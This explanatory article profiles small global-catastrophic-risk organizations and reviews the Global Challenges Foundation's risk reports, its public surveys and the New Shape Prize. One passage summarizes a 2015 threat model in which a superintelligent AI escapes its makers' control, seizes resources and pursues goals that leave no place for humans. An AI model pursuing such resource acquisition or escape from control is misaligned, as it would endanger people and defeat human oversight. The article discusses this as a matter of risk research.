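# Smaller and Regional Organizations Working on Global Catastrophic Risk

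## What are the smaller catastrophic-risk organizations, and what does each do?

A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is the risk of an event that could kill a significant fraction of humanity or cause a comparable loss of well-being across the world. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's potential. The best-known work on both comes from research centers such as the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Smaller organizations working on these risks include a foundation in Stockholm, a food-research group in Colorado, an awareness campaign in Amsterdam, a futurists' network in Washington, a legal institute that once studied several risks and now studies only AI, and regional groups in Latin America and New Zealand.

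The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a volume he co-edited made "global catastrophic risk" prominent in 2008, according to *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a review of the academic literature. The review's lead author works at the small Colorado group.

Nuclear war is the usual example of a global catastrophe that may not be an existential one. *Islands, nuclear winter and trade disruption*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a figure of perhaps 30 to 75 million deaths from the initial destruction, which would also wreck ports, railways, power and factories and possibly cut off trade. Extinction might still seem unlikely, because the cooling after such a war would hit some regions much harder than others, and a few island nations would come through relatively well. Jehn and colleagues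 list a long-lasting global dictatorship, along with permanent global collapse, among the outcomes that researchers rank with extinction. A dictatorship that never ended could kill far fewer people than a nuclear war and still be an existential catastrophe, because the term depends on whether humanity can ever recover.

"A significant fraction" has no number attached, and the small organizations set different thresholds. ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, concentrates on events that could remove 5% or more of the world's calories, or of people's access to them. The Spanish-language Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG, roughly "Global Catastrophic Risks Observatory") uses a looser definition. Its *Latin America and the Management of Global Catastrophic Risks* defines these risks as those that could seriously harm human well-being worldwide, such as a major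 eruption, a pandemic or a nuclear war. COVID-19 would easily meet that definition, but whether it killed a "significant fraction" of humanity is much more doubtful.

### Where the groups come from

Several of the groups grew out of effective altruism (EA) or have close ties to it. EA is a movement that tries to find where money and work do the most good. Many people in the movement also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. This view gives them a reason to worry about extinction, which would remove that future.

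Some of these organizations are explicit about their ties to effective altruism (EA). The Legal Priorities Project, which later became the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), introduced itself as a "new EA organization" and traced its idea to the EA group at Harvard Law School in the fall of 2018. Its founders wanted legal research on the world's most pressing problems, which led them to focus on protecting future generations. The Existential Risk Observatory, based in Amsterdam, told the EA community at its launch that the two had significant overlap. ALLFED's staff and volunteers attend EA conferences from London to Nigeria.

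László Szombatfalvy created the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012. Born in Budapest, he worked as a professional illusionist, fled to Sweden in 1956 and became one of the country's most successful private investors. According to the foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*, he published a book in 2009 on the greatest threats to humanity. The Millennium Project began in 1996, six years before Bostrom's term "existential risk" appeared, after a three-year feasibility study with the United Nations University, the Smithsonian Institution and the Futures Group, a forecasting firm. More than 200 futurists and scholars from about 50 countries took part in the study, and its early test topics were population, the environment and long-range issues for Africa, not human extinction.

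### How small they are

"Smaller" organizations here have a few to a few dozen staff, usually work in one niche, and have little or no university backing. Global Challenges Foundation's *Organisation* page lists seven people in the secretariat, including one on parental leave and her substitute. The Existential Risk Observatory also started with seven people, including an entrepreneur as treasurer and a publishing house employee as secretary. At the upper end, LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that its core team grew from 20 to 28 during 2025.

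The sizes of two groups, ALLFED and the Millennium Project, are hard to measure. Volunteers make up much of ALLFED's team, which covered 28 countries in 2025, when the organization also had to let some people go. The Millennium Project works through 72 "Nodes". Its *Current Activities* describes a Node as a self-organizing group of institutions and individuals that leads on one region or topic and picks its own chair. The project has also gathered the judgments of more than 4,500 people since it began. Neither figure measures its staff, and counting the Nodes as branch offices would greatly overstate its size.

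Headcount alone does not separate these groups from the famous centers. CSER's *About us* page lists a full-time team of fourteen, half the size of LawAI's, but CSER is part of Cambridge. Its founders set out in 2012 to direct a small part of the university's intellectual resources and reputation toward human survival. ALLFED and the Existential Risk Observatory have no comparable reputation to draw on. LawAI is a partial exception. It is independent, but its director, Christoph Winter, is an assistant professor at Cambridge, and one of its two hubs is in the city.

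These groups often work in niches narrow enough that one can claim to be alone in its field. JuanGarcia, Denkenberger and colleagues (2025) call ALLFED the only organization devoted solely to resilience against a global catastrophic failure of the food system in *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights*. The Existential Risk Observatory said in 2021 that it knew of no other group that specialized in explaining existential risk to the general public. Both claims come from the groups themselves. ALLFED's is easy to believe, because few people would think to start a similar organization. The Observatory made its claim before AI risk became front-page news, so even if it was true then, it may not be now.

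### What each one produces

The easiest way to tell the organizations apart is by their output.

The Global Challenges Foundation publishes reports and has run a prize. Szombatfalvy believed that the worst threats come from the world's inability to handle them together, so the foundation focuses as much on the United Nations and international rules as on any particular hazard. Its mission, according to its *About* page, is to bring about changes in global governance that would reduce catastrophic risks, and the foundation works largely through partner organizations. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. Each risk gets a two-page overview, including any existing governance, followed by an article by outside experts. In 2016 the foundation launched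 the New Shape Prize, which asked the public for new ways of making global decisions. Anja Olin Pape, previously head of programmes, became chief executive on July 1, 2026. The announcement, *Anja Olin Pape appointed new Executive Director of GCF* (2026), lists AI among the threats without limiting it to military uses, so the foundation's interest in AI may be wider than its latest report suggests.

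ALLFED does technical research on food. David Denkenberger and Ray Taylor founded it in 2017, and its address is in Lafayette, Colorado. It worries most about an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario (ASRS), in which soot, ash or dust from a nuclear war, a huge eruption or an asteroid impact fills the upper atmosphere and suddenly dims sunlight for years. Harvests would fail in many countries at once, causing what ALLFED calls a global catastrophic food failure, a sudden, worldwide collapse in food production or in people's access to food. Its proposed solution is resilient foods, which people could produce at scale when sunlight, industry or trade has failed. The examples in its *2025 - 2026 Organizational Strategy* include seaweed, protein from single-celled organisms, sugar extracted from wood, and cold-tolerant crops moved to places where they do not grow today.

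ALLFED prepares for the loss of food supplies, whatever the cause. Seaweed farms would be useful after a volcanic eruption as well as after a war, and the group's strategy also covers severe pandemics, simultaneous failures in several major farming regions, and high-altitude electromagnetic pulses (bursts of energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground, which can disable electrical equipment). Some of the sixteen papers it released in 2025 are not directly about food. One is about turning a household oven into a wood-burning stove for heating, and another estimates how many kilometers of city water pipe would freeze in a nuclear winter. The link to food is sometimes indirect. For example, a pandemic that keeps electricity workers at home could stop the food supply even if crops were unharmed.

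The Existential Risk Observatory works to raise public awareness of existential risk. Otto Barten, a physicist and sustainable-energy engineer, founded it in Amsterdam in May 2021. The founders believed that most people had never heard of existential risk because researchers put research ahead of explaining it to outsiders. They argued that greater awareness would bring more talented people into the field, lead to more institutes and make governments give the subject a higher priority. They chose newspapers over social media and aimed for at least 25% more articles in major Dutch outlets using the words "existential risk" in a relevant sense by the end of March 2022. The founding mission covered human extinction in general, but Barten has since described the aim as reducing existential risk from AI through media work, events, research and policy advice. He has also argued in *TIME* for an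 international AI safety treaty.

The Millennium Project asks experts what they expect and what they would do about it, then condenses the answers into its *State of the Future* reports and dozens of other studies. *The Millennium Project*, an encyclopedia entry, places its headquarters in Washington, D.C., and names Jerome C. Glenn as founder and executive director. It became independent of the American Council for the United Nations University in 2009. Unlike the other organizations in this section, it studies the future in general, and catastrophe is only one of its many subjects. It is included here mainly because of its recent work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks at or above human level. The project has a three-phase study of how to govern the transition to AGI and a second study of what AGI could do to social cohesion by 2035.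 It also lobbies on AGI at the UN, where it works with the council of former presidents of the General Assembly.

LawAI produces legal analysis. Winter and Eric Martínez met at Harvard Law School and launched it there in 2019 as the Legal Priorities Project, with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. The project studied problems ranging from pandemic preparedness to the design of institutions until its leaders decided that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time and dropped the rest. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* describes three teams. One advises on American law and policy, and another works on the European Union's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice. The third, Legal Frontiers, does slower, more speculative work on topics such as law-following AI, which means designing AI agents to refuse actions that break the law. The institute also trains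 young lawyers through research fellowships, and its alumni have gone on to government, AI companies and universities.

The regional groups try to get particular governments to prepare. ORCG took its present form in February 2023. *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023* (JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues, 2023) calls it a "scientific diplomacy organization" that puts officials in Spanish-speaking countries in touch with experts and writes proposals for them. Its new team began with food security, pandemic detection and AI regulation in Latin America and Spain. By the time of its review (ORCG, 2024), it had surveyed biosafety needs across nine countries, studied how Argentina could feed itself through a nuclear winter, and contributed to the working groups on the EU's code of practice for AI. In April 2025 ORCG warned that it might have to stop everything except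 its AI projects, and by November ALLFED was taking over contacts that ORCG had built up in Latin America.

Islands for the Future of Humanity, a registered charity in New Zealand, researches how the country could cope with a global catastrophe. New Zealand could be one of the better places to survive a nuclear winter, but its fuel, transport and communications depend on places that might no longer function. The charity calls the country "the last bus stop on the global supply chain". It shares its work with the public through a blog, journalists and meetings, and its executive director, Matt Boyd, also writes for policymakers. Boyd and Wilson's *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* discusses a draft briefing on long-term resilience to hazards that the New Zealand government released in August 2025.

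The risks in the last column of the table have changed over time. LawAI and the Existential Risk Observatory started with a broad focus and narrowed it to AI, while the Millennium Project added AGI to its already long list.

| Organization | Founded | Base | Main product | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Challenges Foundation | 2012 | Stockholm | Reports; a prize for new forms of global governance | Climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, military AI, asteroids |
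| ALLFED | 2017 | Lafayette, Colorado; team in many countries | Technical research on resilient foods; policy advice | Food failure after nuclear war, eruptions, pandemics, loss of infrastructure or multiple crop failures |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 2021 | Amsterdam | Media work and events for the general public | AI; at first, human extinction from any cause |
| Millennium Project | 1996 | Washington, D.C.; 72 Nodes worldwide | Expert panels, *State of the Future* reports, lobbying at the UN | Long-term global problems in general, with recent emphasis on AGI |
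| Institute for Law & AI (formerly Legal Priorities Project) | 2019 | Washington, D.C., and Cambridge, UK | Legal research, policy advice, fellowships | AI; earlier also pandemics and institutional design |
| ORCG | 2023 | Latin America and Spain | Policy proposals and reports in Spanish | AI, biological risks, food loss in an ASRS |
| Islands for the Future of Humanity | By 2025 | New Zealand | National resilience research and public education | Nuclear war, extreme pandemics, super-eruptions, solar storms, technological catastrophe |

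## What do the Global Challenges Foundation's reports and surveys say about the gravest risks?

László Szombatfalvy founded the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012, when he was in his mid-eighties. He died ten years later, but the foundation still works from his analysis of the problem. In its early years it focused mainly on climate change, other environmental damage and political violence, and on how poverty and rapid population growth contribute to them. According to the foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, published in February 2015, these problems appear insurmountable without an international body that has a mandate to make decisions. On this view, countries already have plenty of agreements but nobody who can enforce them.

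The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) supports this, reporting that countries have met only about a tenth of the hundreds of environmental and development targets they have agreed on. But governments that miss voluntary targets because they don't want to meet them have little reason to create a body that could force them to. The foundation has no full answer to this problem, though it has surveyed the public on whether they would accept such a body.

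Szombatfalvy also used to point out that the world is not equipped to manage disasters that are very unlikely and very large. The early reports are mostly about such disasters, while the latest is mostly about rules. In *Forward* (2026), Jens Orback, the foundation's strategic advisor, says he likes rules because they protected him when he was the smallest child in his class.

### Twelve risks with an "infinite impact"

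Oxford researchers did much of the work on the 2015 report. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed, wrote the chapter on the twelve risks. Dennis Pamlin of the foundation managed the project and wrote the rest. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute helped them work out how to choose the risks.

Pamlin and Armstrong used "infinite impact" to mean either the end of all human life or a collapse of civilization into great suffering, with no recovery. This is close to what other researchers call an existential catastrophe. They chose the label to show that ordinary tools, such as economists' discounting of future harm, work badly for disasters of this size. That seems right, but analysts usually calculate risk as probability times impact, and an infinite impact times any probability above zero is still infinite. A one-in-a-million risk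 would then be exactly as bad as a one-in-ten risk, so anyone deciding which risk to work on first still needs the probabilities.

The list began with a search of the academic literature for risks with some estimate suggesting an infinite impact. It was narrowed to risks that people could do something about, compared with the priorities of other organizations, and then taken to two workshops in January 2014, one with risk researchers in Oxford and one with finance experts in London. Tsunamis and chemical pollution were left out because the damage would be too limited, and nearby gamma-ray bursts because nobody could do anything useful about them. Population growth was also dropped because it does its harm through climate change and ecological collapse. Workshop participants removed nothing and added "global system collapse", a worldwide economic or social breakdown.

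The final list has five current risks: extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, pandemics and system collapse. Asteroids and super-volcanoes are the natural risks, and synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI and "unknown consequences" are the emerging ones. The twelfth risk is bad global governance in the future, which could mean a totalitarian world state or just a failure to solve solvable problems such as extreme poverty.

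Pamlin and Armstrong did not think any of the twelve risks was likely to end civilization directly. They worried more about a disaster big enough to cross what they called the infinite threshold, after which one collapse could set off another. So for most of the risks they gave two probabilities, one for crossing the threshold and one for an infinite impact. Both cover the next 100 years, or 200 for climate change. The infinite-impact figures for risks other than AI run from 0.00003% to 0.1%. For AI, Pamlin and Armstrong put both probabilities at 0–10%. This range is too wide to be much of a guide to how likely the disaster is, but its upper end is 100 times the highest infinite-impact figure for any other risk. They called all of these numbers placeholders and hoped to improve them with expert surveys, simulations and other methods.

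### The car-crash comparison

The foundation's next report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), described the main risks, how they relate to one another and who ought to act on them. The foundation counts it as the first in its Global Catastrophic Risks series. Four of the five authors worked for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, and the fifth at the Future of Humanity Institute. The report counted any event that would kill at least a tenth of the world's population, a lower threshold than an infinite impact.

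One claim from the report traveled much further than the rest: that human extinction is over five times likelier than a car crash to kill the average person. The claim starts from a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. If that chance never changes, humanity has a 0.999 probability of surviving any one year, and the probability of surviving a century is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times. The chance of extinction within the century is whatever remains:

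1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 1 − 0.905 = 0.095, or about 9.5%

For the other half of the comparison, *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (Geier, 2016) put an American's chance of dying in a crash at 1 in 9,395 per year, or about 1 in 120 over a lifetime. Comparing this with 9.5% is slightly unfair, because the 9.5% covers a century and the lifetime figure covers about 78 years. Over 78 years, the assumed extinction risk is 7.5%, still roughly nine times the risk from cars. The arithmetic was correct, but the assumed annual risk of 0.1% was a problem.

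The 0.1% figure came from the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change. Economists usually count a benefit for less the further in the future it falls. Stern thought it wrong to value people's welfare less merely because they live later, and he accepted discounting it only because there might be no one alive to enjoy it. He needed a number for that possibility in his model and used 0.1% a year, which was not based on an estimate of the odds of extinction. The number also keeps the sums finite. Without discounting, an equal benefit every year forever adds up to infinity, but at 0.1% a year the total is about 1,000 times the yearly benefit.

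Taken as a forecast, a constant risk of 0.1% a year gives civilization less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, about as long as people have been farming. That is an odd result, and it would need an argument to support it. The Stern Review did not offer one because it did not need to.

*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), by the risk communication specialist Peter Sandman, gives the fullest account of what happened next. It traces how the number's meaning changed from one text to another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote in the body of the report that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% chance, which was just about accurate. A full-page quotation in the same report then called it an "estimate". *The Atlantic* built an article around the comparison on April 29, 2016, and other outlets followed. In *Fortune*, Geier credited the report to a "UK-based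 Global Challenges Forum". Symons (2016), in *Existential risk #1*, presented the 9.5% as the report's own figure for the next 100 years. BioEdge's *The end is nigh!* (2016) said "Oxford experts" had calculated the risk, though no one at Oxford had.

A critic on Tumblr went back to the Stern Review and explained the mistake. The Global Priorities Project accepted the main point, published an erratum that linked to the critic's post, and got *The Atlantic* to correct its article. The correction introduced a new error by giving the risk as .01 a year instead of .001. Salil Mehta, a statistician who had led an analytics team at the US Treasury, was harsher. In *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic “Mass Extinction” Article*, Mehta (2016) argued that "egregious probability blunders" overwhelmed the report's analysis.

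Sandman was more forgiving. He thought the authors had done about as much as anyone could expect to put things right, and that their argument barely depended on the number. People wear seat belts even though they will probably never need them, so the world could reasonably prepare for unlikely catastrophes too. This is a fair defense of the report's general message. He also thought the comparison was cautious, because the report counted events that kill only a tenth of humanity, and those must be more likely than extinction.

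That second point is weaker than it looks. In a disaster that kills one person in ten, each person has a one-in-ten chance of dying. If such disasters had a 0.1% chance each year, they would add 0.01% to a person's yearly risk of death, which is almost exactly the risk from cars. The risk from catastrophes would be much larger than the risk from cars only if the chance of total extinction were high or the chance of smaller catastrophes were much higher than 0.1%. No one has good evidence for either. Vice correctly reported that the Stern Review "stipulates" the 0.1%, and cited the resulting 9.5% risk over a century alongside a 2008 survey in which experts put the risk of extinction this century at 19%. Unlike the Stern Review, those experts were trying to estimate the risk, but they had no record of past extinctions to work from.

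### From forecasters to specialists

After 2016 the foundation stopped relying on a single team to assess everything and asked specialists from many institutions to write about their own fields. Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER, wrote the introduction to the 2017 edition, which CSER's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2017* (2017) describes as an annual analysis of the greatest threats to humanity. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, contributed to the foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2018* (2018). The foundation recruited NASA's planetary defense officer, Lindley Johnson, and the infectious-disease specialist David Heymann for its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020).

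The foundation has skipped some years in the series. Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025) lists editions for 2016, 2017, 2018, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024, and confirms that the foundation now publishes one every two years. The 2026 edition came out on December 15, 2025.

The authorship has changed as well. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) still had a contributor from the Future of Humanity Institute, Ben Snodin. The 2026 edition has seven outside authors, who work on climate, ecosystems, arms control, international politics and space, and none of them comes from a center for existential risk. The foundation's definition of a global catastrophic risk is also looser now. It describes a risk that can threaten the lives of a large part of humanity across several continents, with no minimum death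 toll and no requirement that civilization fail to recover.

Most of the risks on the 2015 list have no chapter in the 2026 report, including super-volcanoes, nanotechnology, system collapse and pandemics. The omission of pandemics is hard to understand because, according to Sandman, the only two events in history that killed a tenth of humanity were pandemics. The chapter on weapons of mass destruction covers biological weapons but not natural outbreaks. Bad governance, the twelfth risk of 2015, has no separate chapter because it is now the subject of the whole report.

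### Five risks and one remedy

The 2026 report opens with an article on the stability of the Earth system by Fatima Denton of the United Nations University and Johan Rockström of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Scientists have identified nine "planetary boundaries", safe limits on things like climate change, freshwater use and fertilizer pollution. Denton and Rockström report that people have now crossed seven of them. They call for halving emissions every decade until 2050, restoring damaged ecosystems and writing the boundaries into international law.

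Manjana Milkoreit of the University of Oslo wrote the climate chapter, which is about tipping points. These are thresholds beyond which part of the Earth system, such as an ice sheet or a rainforest, changes abruptly and often permanently. Climate policy mostly relies on temperature targets and carbon budgets. Milkoreit objects that these tools suit gradual, reversible damage, whereas a lost ice sheet does not come back when emissions fall. Politicians who face an election in a few years are also making choices that will play out over centuries or millennia. She spends much of the chapter calling for more "imagination" in government, which would be hard to put into law. Her more concrete proposals are to build early-warning systems into official decision-making, to give future generations representatives in parliaments, courts and climate bodies, and to connect the Paris Agreement's regular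 review of progress to citizens' assemblies.

The chapter on ecological collapse is the most political of the five. David Obura, chair of the international scientific panel on biodiversity, IPBES, argues that powerful countries have used up much of their own natural wealth and now rely on importing other people's. He therefore wants African, Asian, Latin American and ocean countries to gain a fair share of power in international bodies, and economic decisions to reflect what nature is worth. At the local level he favors projects that serve several goals at once, such as biodiversity, food, water and health. IPBES has assessed more than 70 such options. Obura admits that equalizing power is "a tall order" and hopes that growing damage from disasters will push governments to do it. It might, but disasters can also make countries more protective of what they have.

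Wilfred Wan, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers weapons of mass destruction and focuses on how a conventional war could turn nuclear. His best example is the Ukrainian drone attack of June 2025, which damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers. Ukraine used conventional weapons, but the bombers were part of Russia's nuclear forces. If the Russian government had seen the raid as a Western attempt to weaken its nuclear deterrent, it might have responded far more dangerously. Cyberattacks and attacks on satellites create similar confusion, because the same systems may serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

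Wan's recommendations are the most practical in the report. He wants nuclear-armed states to tell one another which actions they would treat as an escalation, set up hotlines, and give advance notice of risky operations. He also proposes adding a body to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review process to track new technology, bringing companies such as SpaceX into the discussion, and including precision conventional weapons in future arms control talks. These steps require little trust between rivals, and Wan says they would only give states time to work toward a more ambitious agreement.

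The chapter on asteroids is the most optimistic. Romana Kofler, of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, describes the case of 2024 YR4, an asteroid that a telescope in Chile first reported on December 27, 2024. A month later, astronomers put the chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 at 1.3%. This was above the 1% level at which the UN has to warn its members, so the office sent a formal notice to every member state for the first time. The odds rose to 3.1% and then fell to 0.004% by February 24, 2025, as more observations came in. Kofler recommends continued cooperation on detection and deflection, and more help for countries that cannot track asteroids themselves. The UN has named 2029 the year of asteroid awareness because the asteroid Apophis will pass safely within about 32,000 kilometers of Earth that April.

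The asteroid 2024 YR4 was about 60 meters across. An impact could have caused severe damage up to 80 kilometers away, which would be terrible for a city but far short of a global catastrophe. Asteroids that could threaten civilization are more than a kilometer wide, and astronomers think they have found over 96% of them. The chapter describes a success in governance. In their conclusion, three of the foundation's staff, including Anja Olin Pape, point out that countries have agreed on what to do when an asteroid has a 1% chance of hitting Earth, but have no comparable agreement for a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, which they consider far more likely.

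Asteroids are the easy case in this contrast. Anyone with the right telescope can check the orbit, nobody makes money from an impact, and a warning costs almost nothing. Cutting emissions would cost powerful industries a great deal, and limiting weapons means giving up a possible advantage over a rival. So the success with 2024 YR4 is evidence that governments can agree on rules in advance when their interests align, but much weaker evidence that better institutions would produce agreement where interests conflict.

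When it launched the report, the Global Challenges Foundation noted that all the authors agree on the need for better global governance. But the foundation chose the authors and has close ties to some of them. Denton and Rockström co-chair the Earth Commission, a scientific body on planetary boundaries, whose *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025) calls the foundation one of the commission's key supporters. Rockström also sat on the foundation's board in 2015, and the foundation's staff name SIPRI, Wan's employer, as a partner. The authors are leading figures in their fields, and these ties don't make their chapters wrong, but their agreement on the foundation's central belief adds little evidence for it.

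The staff end by calling for better-connected institutions, more respect for existing law and more influence for the Global South. Their partners are working on specific proposals of this kind, including a UN commissioner for future generations, a law making the mass destruction of ecosystems an international crime, and a revision of the UN Charter.

### How AI shrank to a military problem

In the 2015 report, Armstrong worried about AI systems so intelligent that neither their makers nor an international regulator could easily control them. He expected such a system to make itself smarter and acquire as many resources as it could, whatever it had been built to do, because both would help with almost any goal. If its goals left no place for human survival, it would be driven to create a world without humans. He therefore thought AI was the only one of the twelve risks that made extinction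 more likely than a lesser disaster. The report's use of the same 0–10% range for both of its measures fits this view. Armstrong also thought a controlled AI of that power could deal with most of the other eleven risks, a benefit no other risk on the list offered. He mentioned AI-enabled warfare only in passing.

The 2026 report's chapter on AI is entirely about warfare. Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, writes about decision-support systems, which several armed forces already use to analyze battlefield data and recommend actions to commanders. She thinks these systems could start a war that nobody wanted, or make an existing one worse, because they leave people less time to think and can behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in their training data. An enemy could also feed them false information. She is most concerned about AI in the command and control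 of nuclear weapons, where leaders might feel forced to authorize a strike before they understand what is happening.

Garcia's chapter describes AI as unreliable software that people trust too much and too quickly, with no aims of its own. To address this, she wants permanent international bodies for military AI, more openness between rival states, clear legal responsibility for what the systems do, and safety requirements that apply from the first stages of design. She acknowledges that the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva work by consensus, so a few countries can hold them up. In November 2024, 165 countries voted for a UN resolution on military AI and two voted against, but the major military powers might not take part if the negotiations moved to the General Assembly.

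Garcia's chapter does not replace Armstrong's, although the risks she describes are real and some are more immediate than his were in 2015. Rules for battlefield software would do little about a civilian system that its developers could not control. The foundation may have chosen to cover military AI because diplomats are already negotiating about it, which gives a governance organization something to influence. One of its partners, Article 36, is campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons. LawAI and the Existential Risk Observatory moved in the opposite direction over roughly the same period and now work only on AI. The foundation's website labels the chapter simply "Artificial Intelligence", so readers could easily miss how narrow the foundation's coverage is.

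### What the opinion surveys asked

The foundation has also paid pollsters to ask the public about catastrophic risks. The first wave, ComRes' *Global Risks Survey* (2017), ran online from April 27 to May 10, 2017. It covered 8,101 adults aged 18 to 64, about 1,000 in each of Australia, Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents saw a list of seven threats, described as hypothetical events with the "potential to affect 10% of the global population, or more". They said how far they agreed that each could count as a global catastrophic risk and how urgently the world needed to respond to it.

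Eco-Business' *Eight in 10 people now see climate change as a “catastrophic risk”* (2017) reported that 84% put climate change in that category, slightly fewer than for other large-scale environmental damage or for political violence that escalates into war. Weapons of mass destruction ranked lower. The same respondents ranked the same risks differently on urgency. In ComRes' *Global Challenges Foundation Global Risks Survey* (2017), weapons of mass destruction came first with 62%, followed by political violence with 57% and climate change with 56%.

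| Year | Pollster | Who took part | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ComRes | 8,101 adults in eight countries | 85% want to reform the UN; 71% want a new supranational body |
| 2018 | ComRes | 10,030 adults in ten countries | A majority think the world has become more dangerous |
| 2020 | Novus | About 10,000 people in ten countries | 77% want to reform the UN; 67% want a new supranational body |
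| 2025 | Nira Data, for Democracy Without Borders | People in 101 countries | 40% support a world parliament; 27% oppose it |

ComRes added Russia and Sweden for the 2018 wave. Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a world parliament, took the results to mean that the public was increasingly open to decisions made above the national level. In 2020 the foundation kept the same ten countries but switched to the Swedish pollster Novus, which interviewed around 1,000 people in each, according to Hansson's *Survey shows the general public is ready for discussions about population*. This time 67% agreed that "a new global supranational organisation should be created" to make binding decisions on global risks, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* (2020).

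Support for a new world body was 71% in the 2017 survey and 67% in the 2020 survey, while support for UN reform was 85% and then 77%. These results don't establish that support fell, because the 2020 survey had a different pollster, included two new countries, and used different wording. ComRes had described the new body's decisions as "enforceable", while Novus called them "binding". Any of these changes could move the result by a few points.

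The most recent survey the foundation has promoted is much larger. Its partner Democracy Without Borders commissioned it, and the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global public survey opinion on a world parliament* (2026) calls it the largest poll ever on the subject. Nira Data conducted the survey from September 5 to 19, 2025 (Democracy Without Borders, 2026). Across 101 countries, home to 90% of the world's population, 40% supported a parliament elected by the world's citizens to deal with global issues, 27% opposed it and 33% were neutral. Supporters outnumbered opponents in 85 countries. The other 16 were mostly rich democracies, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, as UNPA Campaign's *Global survey reinforces case for a UN Parliamentary Assembly* acknowledges.

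This is probably the most useful result of the four waves, partly because it is less favorable to the cause. The question was about a specific institution, and people could say that they had no view, as a third of them did. Among those who took a side, 60% were in favor. EJIL: Talk!'s *Public majorities worldwide support a democratic world government focused on global issues*, a separate academic work, found a similar split between countries, with less support in free countries than in partly free or unfree ones, where support averaged 75%. It suggested that people in democracies may fear losing what they have. This is awkward for the foundation because the United States and the United Kingdom have vetoes on the UN Security Council and could block a change to the UN Charter.

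A more basic problem with the surveys as evidence about risk is that people can agree that something is a catastrophic risk without having thought about it before. In the 2017 survey, the AI item described a technology that could acquire "superhuman knowledge" and make decisions of its own that "might become threats to humanity". Someone who agreed that this could be a global catastrophic risk was mostly agreeing with the description. The word "affect" also set a very low bar, because a disaster can affect a tenth of humanity without killing many people. This may help explain why the public ranked environmental damage such as pollution above climate change, although Pamlin and Armstrong had left chemical pollution off their list two years earlier for being too limited.

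A fixed list also limits which risks can rank first. In the same year, Pew Research Center (2017) asked people in 38 countries whether various things were a major threat to their own country, and the Islamic State group and climate change were among the top answers. The foundation's respondents could not choose the Islamic State because it was not on their list. Neither poll used an open question, so neither measured what people worry about when they aren't given a list.

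Nearly nine in ten people in the 2017 survey said they would change their standard of living if it would prevent a future climate catastrophe. The wording made success certain and left the size of the sacrifice unspecified, so the result is weak evidence of how they would vote on a fuel tax. ComRes also left out everyone over 64 and weighted its results by age, gender and region, but not by income or education. In India and South Africa, people who answered online surveys in 2017 were probably better off and better educated than the average adult. The surveys are more useful for comparing groups that answered the same question at the same time, as with the divide between rich democracies and most other countries in 2025.

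## What came of the New Shape Prize for redesigning global governance?

In 2017, the Global Challenges Foundation was running a competition for better ways to govern global risks while its pollsters asked the public about a new supranational body.

Entrants had to deal with the lack of enforcement that worried the foundation's founder. A country that cuts its emissions or scraps its weapons bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everyone else, so it may prefer to let others go first. Treaties bind only the countries that join them, and countries can usually leave. WNYC's *Win $1 Million For Your Bright Idea To Fix The World* (2017) quotes the MIT economist Abhijit Banerjee, who had no part in the competition, as saying that "countries get away with whatever they want to do."

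### The rules and the money

The Global Challenges Foundation launched the New Shape Prize in November 2016 with a fund of $5 million. In its announcement, the foundation (2016) asked for a way of making decisions that could cope with climate change, other environmental damage, war and extreme poverty while the world's population grew. It ruled out solutions to individual risks.

Fundit's *New Shape Prize* reproduces the original call. Anyone could submit an entry of up to 9,250 words in any of six languages. A good model had to serve all of humanity equally, reach decisions without crippling delays, ensure they were carried out, and finance itself fairly. It also had to keep disputes from turning into wars, allow for its own revision, and hold its leaders to account. Political feasibility had no separate heading, though the judges would give credit for good ideas about how to establish a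 model.

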